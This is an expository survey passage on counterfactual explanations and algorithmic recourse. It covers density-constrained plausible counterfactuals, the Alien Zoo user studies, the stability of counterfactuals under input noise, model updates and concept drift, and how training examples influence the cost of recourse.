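In one example from the Iris data, the closest counterfactual lowered the sepal length by 1.53 standardized units. When correlations were taken into account, the best action lowered the petal width by 1.37. According to the formula, this also lowers the petal length by about 0.23 and the sepal length by about 0.06. Across three data sets, the two kinds of counterfactual mostly changed the same features, but on the tumour data they differed in about two features on average.

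Artelt and Hammer concede that correlation is not causation, that the matrix captures only linear relationships and that the formula ignores the order in which changes happen. The first is a serious limitation for recourse. If income and age correlate among applicants, then under the formula an action that raises income also makes the applicant older. The matrix is also symmetric, so income affects savings exactly as strongly as savings affect income. Artelt and Hammer allow a different matrix for each person or group, but someone would have to supply it.

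The same paper proposes a second way to make counterfactuals plausible, which builds each one as a weighted combination of given building blocks. If every weighted average of the blocks lies where the data are dense enough, so does the counterfactual. With ten blocks learned from the digits data, the requested digit was often clearly recognizable, though again no users took part.

### When the classifier no longer matters

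In the income example, the bank could raise its boundary from 2,700 to 3,000 dollars and the plausible counterfactual would still be 3,200. Artelt and Hammer's 2020 paper turns this observation into a theorem. Let $x^*$ be the point nearest to $x$ at which the target class has a density of at least $\delta$. Suppose the classifier labels $x$ correctly and gives $x^*$ the target label. Then

$$\arg\min_{x'}\{\theta(x',x): h(x')=y',\;p(x',y')\ge\delta\}=\arg\min_{x'}\{\theta(x',x): p(x',y')\ge\delta\}.$$

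The result follows because $x^*$ is the nearest sufficiently dense point and also receives the desired prediction, so it is the nearest sufficiently dense point with that prediction. All classifiers that are good enough in this local sense therefore share the same plausible counterfactual, and one can compute it without using any of them.

Artelt and Hammer see signs of this in their experiment. With the constraint, the median distance on Iris was 4.06 for both classifiers, and the two distances on the digits were close. But equal distances are weak evidence, because the distances on the digits were almost identical without the constraint too (36.74 and 36.69), even though the pictured counterfactuals differed between the two models. With the constraint, the two models produced nearly the same images, which is better evidence.

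The theorem usefully simplifies the optimization problem, but it also raises an objection. If very different models receive the same explanation, that explanation describes the data and doesn't show how the models differ. In his Delft University of Technology dissertation, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, Altmeyer (2026) rejects "plausibility at all costs" for similar reasons. He wants a counterfactual to be faithful first and plausible second, where "faithful" means typical of what the model has learned about the target class.

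His example is a simple neural network that reads handwritten digits. He used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The closest counterfactual was almost indistinguishable from the 9, and another looked like an adversarial example. The third method, REVISE, searches the compressed space of a separate generative model, and its result looked far more like a real 7. The network gave all three images a high probability of being a 7, so its predictions are no reason to prefer one over the others. The REVISE image may look realistic only because of the generative model.

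Altmeyer and three co-authors developed ECCCo, a method that needs no separate model. It looks for inputs that the classifier itself scores as typical of the target class and for which its predictions are certain. They compared the methods on Californian housing data, using ordinary neural networks and networks that had also learned to model the inputs. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Networks | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
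|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Closest | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Also model the inputs | Closest | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The most faithful counterfactuals were the least plausible for the ordinary networks, but this conflict nearly disappeared for networks that had learned the data better. The faithfulness measure favours ECCCo because it compares counterfactuals with samples drawn using the same score that ECCCo optimizes. Altmeyer did not test the density constraint itself.

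Artelt and Hammer could reply that their general formulation keeps the condition $h(x')=y'$, so the actual model always gives the counterfactual the desired label. The classifier has no effect on the counterfactual only if it agrees with the data at $x^*$. If it disagrees there, the counterfactual moves, and comparing it with $x^*$ shows the disagreement. An applicant may also prefer a target that any reasonable model would accept to one that depends on a quirk of this bank's model. The group has also argued that plausible counterfactuals are more stable.

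Making counterfactuals plausible doesn't help someone who wants to find a model's quirks. The counterfactual in which a house becomes cheaper as it grows is absurd advice for an owner, but it shows an auditor that the model has learned an odd relationship between size and price. A density constraint would probably have produced an ordinary cheap house and hidden the problem.

### Closest and plausible counterfactuals in the Alien Zoo

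In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) used an online game to test whether plausible counterfactuals help people, expecting that they would. In the game, Alien Zoo, players look after a pack of aliens and choose how many leaves of five plants to feed them, up to six of each, without knowing which plants are healthy. A decision tree predicts from the chosen diet whether the pack grows or shrinks. Feeding the pack more of plant 2 increased growth, but only if the diet also included one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5.

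Each player started with ten aliens and made twelve feeding decisions. After every second decision, the game showed the last two diets with counterfactuals, which were diets that would have led to better results. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, and the other saw "plausible" ones, which here meant diets that occurred in the training data. The study did not use the density constraint.

Kuhl and her co-authors recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk in November 2021 and assigned them to the groups at random. They excluded 26 who had rushed, failed attention checks or kept giving the same answers, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible one. They measured pack size, decision time, knowledge of which plants mattered, and opinions of the explanations.

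The closest group ended with larger packs. The two groups' growth curves differed significantly (round-by-group interaction, F(11, 792) = 2.119, p = .017), but the effect was small (partial eta squared = 0.029). In follow-up tests, the groups differed significantly only in rounds 11 (p = .012, d = 0.69) and 12 (p < .001, d = 1.10), where d is the difference in standard deviations. Averaged over all rounds, the groups did not differ significantly (p = .112).

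Closest counterfactuals showed no advantage on the other measures. Both groups became faster at the same rate. When asked which plants were relevant, the closest group classified 2.85 of the five correctly and the plausible group 3.21. For irrelevant plants, the scores were 3.13 and 3.18. Neither difference was significant. The plausible group scored significantly above the 2.5 expected from guessing on both questions, and the closest group only on the question about irrelevant plants. Both groups rated the explanations equally helpful and usable.

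The result on pack size is less secure because the game multiplied the pack by the predicted growth rate. A few successful players could therefore build up very large packs by the last rounds, when the groups differed. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) changed the rule for this reason in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, so that each decision added or removed at most ten aliens.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that closest counterfactuals felt *more* plausible to the players. Psychologists have found that people judge an imagined event as more plausible the more it resembles what actually happened, and a closest counterfactual resembles the diet the player chose. A larger change may also be harder to take in. Players who know nothing about aliens also can't tell which diets are common.

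This last point limits how far the study's results apply to loans or medicine. A loan applicant can recognize an absurd target, such as a negative debt or thirty years of employment at the age of 25. In the game no diet was absurd, because players could combine the plants freely. The full data set contained every combination equally often, and the researchers kept a sample of 10,922 rows out of about 3.3 million so that the closest and the plausible counterfactuals would differ. Whether a diet was in the sample therefore had nothing to do with how realistic it was. The plausibility constraint made the suggested changes larger and gave the players no useful information. The experiment is good evidence that more distant counterfactuals hinder learners, but a weak test of plausibility where some targets are impossible.

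### Explanations compared with none, and better with worse

The study with the revised rule compared players who received closest counterfactuals with players who saw only a summary of their past choices. In the first experiment, with 39 players in the analysis, growth depended on three plants. Nobody without explanations ended with more than the minimum of two aliens, while the packs of players given counterfactuals grew. In the second experiment, with 43 players and two relevant plants, some players succeeded without explanations, but those given counterfactuals were ahead from the fifth round on.

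Pack size is an imperfect measure of understanding, since a player can copy the suggested diet. In the first experiment, players with counterfactuals also identified the relevant plants better (3.00 correct against 1.90). In the second, the identification scores were almost equal despite the large difference in pack size. Kuhl and colleagues think their measure of identification may have been too coarse. In that experiment, all players with counterfactuals recognized that plant 2 mattered, compared with 57 per cent of the others.

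All of these counterfactuals described better outcomes. In *For Better or Worse*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) asked whether describing worse outcomes also helps people learn. They recruited 161 participants for four groups and analysed the games of 158. The groups received upward counterfactuals ("Your result would have been BETTER if you had selected"), downward ones with "WORSE" instead, one of each, or none. The groups' growth curves differed much more clearly than in the comparison of closest and plausible counterfactuals (F(33, 1694) = 13.114, p < .001, partial eta squared 0.203).

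Players given upward counterfactuals were ahead of those without explanations from round 4, the downward group from round 7 and the mixed group from round 8. The mixed group did better than the group without explanations in the last five rounds. Downward counterfactuals gave no significant advantage over no explanation. The upward group also identified more plants correctly than the downward group, 6.6 against 5.2 out of ten. The group without explanations scored 6.7, but this comparison excluded the many members who had answered "I do not know", which probably left the most knowledgeable ones.

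Kuhl and colleagues attribute the result to "regulatory fit", the idea that people do better when feedback matches their goal, here improvement. A simpler explanation is that an upward counterfactual gives the player a better diet to copy, while a downward one only rules out a diet the player had not chosen. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The four groups rated their feedback about equally, so opinions did not follow performance, as in the comparison of closest and plausible counterfactuals. In AIhub's *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023), an interview about the study, Kuhl said that its generalizability "remains an open question" and that she planned to move to more realistic settings.

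## When the input, the model or the data changes

In the Alien Zoo, the rules of growth never changed, so a diet recommended in one round still worked in the next. Advice given to loan applicants may stop working, because their finances vary from month to month, the bank may retrain its model before they apply again, and its training data change over time.

### Small changes to the input

Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, measure the instability of counterfactuals. They draw a perturbed copy $\tilde x$ of the input $x$ at random and take the expected distance between the counterfactuals of the two:

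$$\mathbb E_{\tilde x\sim p_\epsilon(x)}\bigl[d(\mathrm{CF}(x),\mathrm{CF}(\tilde x))\bigr].$$

For a linear classifier $h(x)=\operatorname{sign}(w^{\top}x)$ with $\|w\|_2=1$, they calculate it exactly. If points on the boundary count as having the desired label, the closest counterfactual under the Euclidean distance is $x-(w^{\top}x)\,w$, the point reached by moving perpendicular to the boundary. Adding noise $\delta$ to the input moves the counterfactual by $\delta-(w^{\top}\delta)\,w$, which is the noise without its component across the boundary. The squared length of this movement is

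$$\|\delta\|^2-(w^{\top}\delta)^2.$$

If each of the $d$ features receives independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, the first term averages $d$ and the second averages 1. The instability, measured as a squared distance, is therefore $d-1$.

Artelt and colleagues call this a "curse of dimensionality", because instability grows with the number of features. But the noise grows too, with an expected squared length of $d$, so the counterfactual moves slightly less than the input does. If each feature received noise of variance $1/d$ instead, the expected squared length of the noise would be 1 for any number of features, and the instability would never exceed 1. In an experiment on artificial data, instability also grew with dimension for decision trees and LVQ, but every feature again received unit noise.

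A small change in the input can move the counterfactual a long way when the decision boundary has several sides. The earlier LVQ model, with a "reject" prototype at $(0,0)$ and "accept" prototypes at $(4,0)$ and $(0,3)$, accepts anyone whose first coordinate exceeds 2 or whose second exceeds 1.5. An applicant at $(1.4,\,0.95)$ has a counterfactual just beyond $(1.4,\,1.5)$, while one at $(1.5,\,0.95)$ has a counterfactual just beyond $(2,\,0.95)$. The applicants are only 0.1 apart, but their counterfactuals are 0.81 apart, and the bank tells them to change different features.

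As a remedy, Artelt and colleagues propose plausible counterfactuals, computed with the density constraint. They added unit Gaussian noise to correctly classified test examples from three data sets and measured the median Manhattan distance between the counterfactuals of the original and noisy examples. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the calculated average size of the noise itself, which is about 0.8 per feature multiplied by the data set's 13, 30 or 64 features.

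| Data | Model | Closest | Plausible | *Noise itself* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Softmax | 10.16 | 1.87 | *10.4* |
| | Decision tree | 9.25 | 2.42 | *10.4* |
| | GLVQ | 9.95 | 1.74 | *10.4* |
| Breast tumours | Softmax | 24.04 | 22.48 | *23.9* |
| | Decision tree | 24.05 | 23.11 | *23.9* |
| | GLVQ | 23.34 | 21.42 | *23.9* |
| Digits | Softmax | 53.71 | 48.78 | *51.1* |
| | Decision tree | 56.56 | 49.40 | *51.1* |
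| | GLVQ | 57.66 | 49.46 | *51.1* |

Plausible counterfactuals were more stable in all nine comparisons, and also when the researchers zeroed up to half of the features instead of adding noise. But the gain varied widely with softmax regression, where the distance fell by 82 per cent on the wine data, 9 per cent on the digits and 6 per cent on the tumour data. These figures are little evidence that the closest counterfactuals are erratic, because they moved about as far as the inputs themselves.

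A low instability score is not always good either. A method that gave every rejected applicant the same target would score zero, even if that target suited most of them poorly. The density constraint may have had a similar effect on the wine data, where the counterfactuals hardly changed when the inputs did.

### Stability and fairness

Artelt and colleagues treat instability as a measure of individual unfairness, because individual fairness means treating similar people similarly. They imagine two financially similar applicants, one of whom needs a slightly higher income while the other needs a much higher one and several other changes. Exact closest counterfactuals cannot differ this much in size if the same distance measures both the applicants' similarity and the size of the change. The applicants' distances to the region of accepted applicants then differ by no more than the distance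 between the two applicants. In the LVQ example, the two applicants need changes of 0.55 and 0.5, but one may find her change much harder in practice because it concerns a different feature.

In their survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) distinguish robustness to input changes, which requires similar counterfactuals for similar people, from fairness, which requires recourse that takes similar effort. They also report a result by Leofante and Potyka that methods returning a single counterfactual may be unable to guarantee robustness to input changes. Leofante and Potyka therefore return a varied set of counterfactuals. In the example, the bank could show both routes to both applicants.

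Counterfactuals can also require more change from one group than from another. Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Explain it in the Same Way!*, reduce such gaps by penalizing counterfactuals that require less change than is typical for the disadvantaged group. This mostly makes recourse harder for everyone. With closest counterfactuals, the median change required rose for both groups in all nine combinations of model and data, even where the gap narrowed.

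### What an update changed

A bank that retrains its model may find few applicants whose decision changed, because model adaptation keeps the new model close to the old one. But two models can also make the same decision for different reasons, as Artelt and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper on model adaptation, so they compare an input's counterfactuals under the old and the new model even when both give it the same label.

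Suppose the old model has weights $(1,0)$ and accepts an applicant if $w^{\top}x$ is positive. An update changes the weights to $(0.6,\,0.8)$. An applicant at $(-1,-1)$ scores $-1$ under the old model and $-1.4$ under the new one, so both reject her. To reach the boundary, she needs a change of

$$1\cdot(1,0)=(1,0)\quad\text{before the update and}\quad 1.4\cdot(0.6,\,0.8)=(0.84,\,1.12)\quad\text{after it.}$$

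The second feature did not matter before the update, and now it needs the larger change. Artelt and colleagues summarize such differences by the Euclidean distance between the two changes or by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine here is $0.84/1.4=0.6$, and the cosine between the two weight vectors is also 0.6. They prove that the two cosines are always equal for linear models like these. Someone who cannot see the weights can thus use a pair of counterfactuals to find how far the decision rule has turned.

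A non-linear model can change a great deal in one region and hardly at all in another, so it matters which inputs are compared. Artelt and colleagues rank inputs by how much their counterfactuals differ between the old and new models. Computing counterfactuals for every candidate would be slow, so for differentiable models they use the gradient of the model's score, which points roughly towards the nearest part of the decision boundary. They use the angle between the old and new gradients as a proxy for the angle between the changes that the two counterfactuals make to the input.

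They tried this on smartphone data from people walking on level ground or on stairs. The 500 highest-ranked inputs, about a third of the test set, showed the same changes as the full set with less noise, which is useful for someone who has to inspect cases by hand. But the ranking selects the inputs whose explanations changed most, so it cannot show how typical those changes are.

In the house-price experiment, the researchers fitted a linear regression to areas with low concentrations of nitric oxides, then refitted it on all areas. They asked for counterfactual houses priced at 20,000 dollars, give or take 5,000. The old and new counterfactuals differed almost only in the nitric oxide feature. The researchers had split the data by that feature, so they largely knew in advance what the check should show.

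In the credit experiment, the researchers trained a decision tree on applicants aged 35 or under, then refitted it on applicants of all ages. After the update, some rejected applicants could have obtained a loan by asking for *more* money. An auditor who compared only the decisions might have missed this.

Hammer has also worked on a feature-based alternative. Muschalik, Fumagalli, Hammer and colleagues (2022) explain model change through a time-varying version of permutation feature importance, which scores a feature by how much shuffling its values worsens the model's predictions. Such a score can show that the loan amount has become more important, but not that asking for a larger loan now helps.

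Artelt and colleagues left a user study of their comparisons to future work, so it is unknown whether auditors would notice a harmful update sooner with pairs of counterfactuals than with a list of changed decisions.

### Holding the new model to old explanations

An auditor who finds an unacceptable change can reject the update or constrain it. For the second option, Artelt and colleagues propose "persistent" explanations, which must remain true under the new model. For example, an old counterfactual must keep its favourable label, or a pertinent positive must still be enough for the original prediction. Either demand amounts to an extra labelled example. Training then minimizes

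$$\theta(h,h')+C\sum_i \ell_{h'}(x_i,y_i)+C'\sum_j \ell_{h'}(x'_j,y'_j).$$

The first term keeps the new model $h'$ close to the old model $h$, the second fits the new data, and the third penalizes violations of the old explanations. In the linear example, the bank would add a point just beyond the old counterfactual $(0,-1)$ and label it "accept".

In the credit experiment, the constraint removed nearly all the cases in which a larger loan would have helped. The formula does not guarantee this, because keeping old counterfactuals valid does not prevent new and stranger ones from appearing, and the penalty can leave some constraints violated. The researchers do not report how much the constraint reduced accuracy. The reduction could be large if the new data show that the old advice led to bad loans.

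### Advice that survives retraining

Most research on model change instead aims to find a counterfactual that will still work after the update. Of the 35 methods that Jiang and colleagues list, 18 address this problem. The usual measure is validity after retraining, the percentage of counterfactuals that still receive the desired label from the updated model.

Suppose the rejected applicant at $(-1,-1)$ follows the old advice and moves to $(0,-1)$, or slightly beyond. Her score under the new model is about $-0.8$, so the bank rejects her again. The nearest target on or beyond both models' boundaries is $(0,0)$, at a distance of 1.41 instead of 1. With that advice she would have had to change more, but the bank would have accepted her.

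Nobody knows the new model when the applicant asks for advice. Some methods assume that the weights will change by at most a fixed amount and search for a counterfactual that stays valid under any such change. Others look for points to which the current model gives a high score, since these usually lie farther from the boundary. Jiang and colleagues report that a high score alone may not ensure robustness for complex non-linear models. Robust counterfactuals often require larger changes from the applicant, though some robust methods find counterfactuals that require smaller changes than those from non-robust methods. None of the studies that Jiang and colleagues surveyed tested the explanations on users.

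Protection against one moderate update may not last if the model keeps changing. In *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026) study models that learn continually from a stream of data. They argue that even robust counterfactuals can become invalid without anyone noticing. Their method repairs an existing counterfactual by sampling points around it to find a direction that restores validity and plausibility, while keeping it close to the original input. On synthetic streams, unrepaired counterfactuals quickly lost validity, whereas repaired ones stayed valid and took less computation than repeatedly generating new ones. An applicant who has spent a year working towards the first target may still object that the bank has changed it.

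A robust counterfactual is more useful to the applicant than a comparison of the two models, because she needs a target that the bank will honour. A persistent explanation could help her even more, since the bank would adjust its model to keep the easier target valid. An auditor needs the comparison, because the robust target $(0,0)$ is acceptable to both models and so does not show that the second feature has begun to matter.

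### What changed in the data

Models often need updating because of concept drift. In *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift*, Hinder and Hammer (2020) explain the drift itself, without reference to the model that makes the decisions. They label each data point with the period it comes from and train a second classifier to predict the period. A counterfactual of this classifier is a similar data point from the other period. For example, the counterfactual of a loan application from before a recession might be a similar application from after it, but with lower savings. This shows the bank how its applicants have changed, but it doesn't show applicants what they could change to get a different decision.

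The method first has to find data points that are worth showing. If $p_x$ is the probability distribution over the periods for a point $x$, and there are $|\mathcal T|$ periods, Hinder and Hammer define

$$i(x)=1-\frac{H(p_x)}{\log|\mathcal T|},$$

where the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. The score is 0 if the point could equally well come from any period and 1 if it can come from only one. They prove that the data drift exactly when the expected score is above zero. An odd data point can have a high score simply because it is rare, so they multiply the score by the density of the data and look for peaks of the product. They then pair each selected point with a similar real example from the other period, which avoids invented, unrealistic counterfactuals.

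One test used records of the Australian electricity market from before and after 2 May 1997, when a new national market opened. The data then gained three features, which are constant in the older records. The explanations identified two of them, demand in Victoria and the transfer of power between states. Earlier research had found that the third, the price in Victoria, barely changed. The method therefore found the right features, but the constant values made the task easy.

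In another test, the digits 1, 3 and 4 appeared before the drift and 7, 8 and 4 after it. The method correctly left out the 4s and tended to pair 1s with 7s and 3s with 8s. These pairs reflect visual similarity, not changes to individual digits. Similarly, a pair of loan applications shows how two periods differ, but not that any applicant's circumstances changed.

Hinder, Artelt and colleagues (2022), in *Contrasting Explanation of Concept Drift*, add an earlier step, drift localization, which identifies the data points that the drift affects. A simpler model can then learn to classify points as before the drift, after it, or unaffected. They tested the explanations on weather data by simulating a faulty sensor. In each of 100 runs per setting, they altered one feature and checked whether the counterfactuals used it significantly more often than average. They scored this by F1, which combines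 missed features and false alarms and equals 1 if there are neither.

The method scored perfectly when the faulty sensor always read zero. With a constant shift, F1 was between 0.90 and 0.92. With added random noise it was 0.87, and it fell to 0.80 when the researchers wrongly marked 40 per cent of the samples as unaffected. The explanations thus tolerated many localization errors, but the errors were simulated, so the experiment did not test how well a real localization method would have done on these data.

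Later work from the group gives reason for caution about this step. In *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026) say that most localization methods rely on local tests, which tend to fail when the data have many features and the drift is faint. In *Conceptualizing Concept Drift*, Roberts, Hinder and colleagues (2025) still describe explaining drift in high-dimensional data as largely unsolved. Their own approach uses concept activation vectors, which are directions in a network's internal representation that correspond to concepts people recognize, such as stripes in an image. Both counterfactual methods also assume a clear moment of change, while many populations of applicants change gradually.

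*Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* (2025) again examines the decision model. The method divides the inputs into groups, finds for each group one change that alters the model's decisions, and compares the groups and their changes before and after the drift. This resembles the 2021 comparison of individual counterfactuals, but an auditor has only a few group-level changes to read.

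### Training examples that make recourse expensive

Even without drift, a few training examples may strongly affect the cost of recourse, which is how much rejected people must change to be accepted. Artelt and Hammer (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations*, try to find the examples that raise the average cost. They train a neural network one example at a time and record how the cost changes after each step. An example's influence is its average effect over many passes in random order. Computing counterfactuals after every step would take too long, so they estimate the cost from the difference between the network's scores for "accept" and "reject".

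They tested the method on medical data from 442 diabetes patients and on 1,000 credit applications. They removed between 1 and 30 per cent of the training examples, starting with the most influential, then retrained the network and computed actual counterfactuals by three methods. The average cost of the counterfactuals fell in almost all cases. Removing examples at random, or removing those that contributed most to predictive performance, often raised the cost.

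The network's predictions also got worse, though less so than when the researchers removed the examples most valuable for prediction. The influence score averages over whichever people the current model rejects, so a lower average does not necessarily mean that anyone has gained. If two rejected applicants face costs of 1 and 9, the average is 5. If the retrained model also rejects a third person, who faces a cost of 1, the average falls to 3.7 although nobody is better off.

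In the credit data, Artelt and Hammer also looked for examples that widen the gap between men's and women's worst-case costs. Removing these examples usually narrowed the gap at least as much as removing those most valuable for prediction, and it damaged the model far less. They tested this only on the split of the data with the largest initial gap, where some narrowing was likely anyway.

They suggest inspecting the influential examples by hand, with deletion or correction only a possible next step. This is sensible, because an example that makes loans harder to get may be an error or an accurate record of someone who could not repay. Inspection could also help expose tampering, since people can manipulate training data to make recourse harder.
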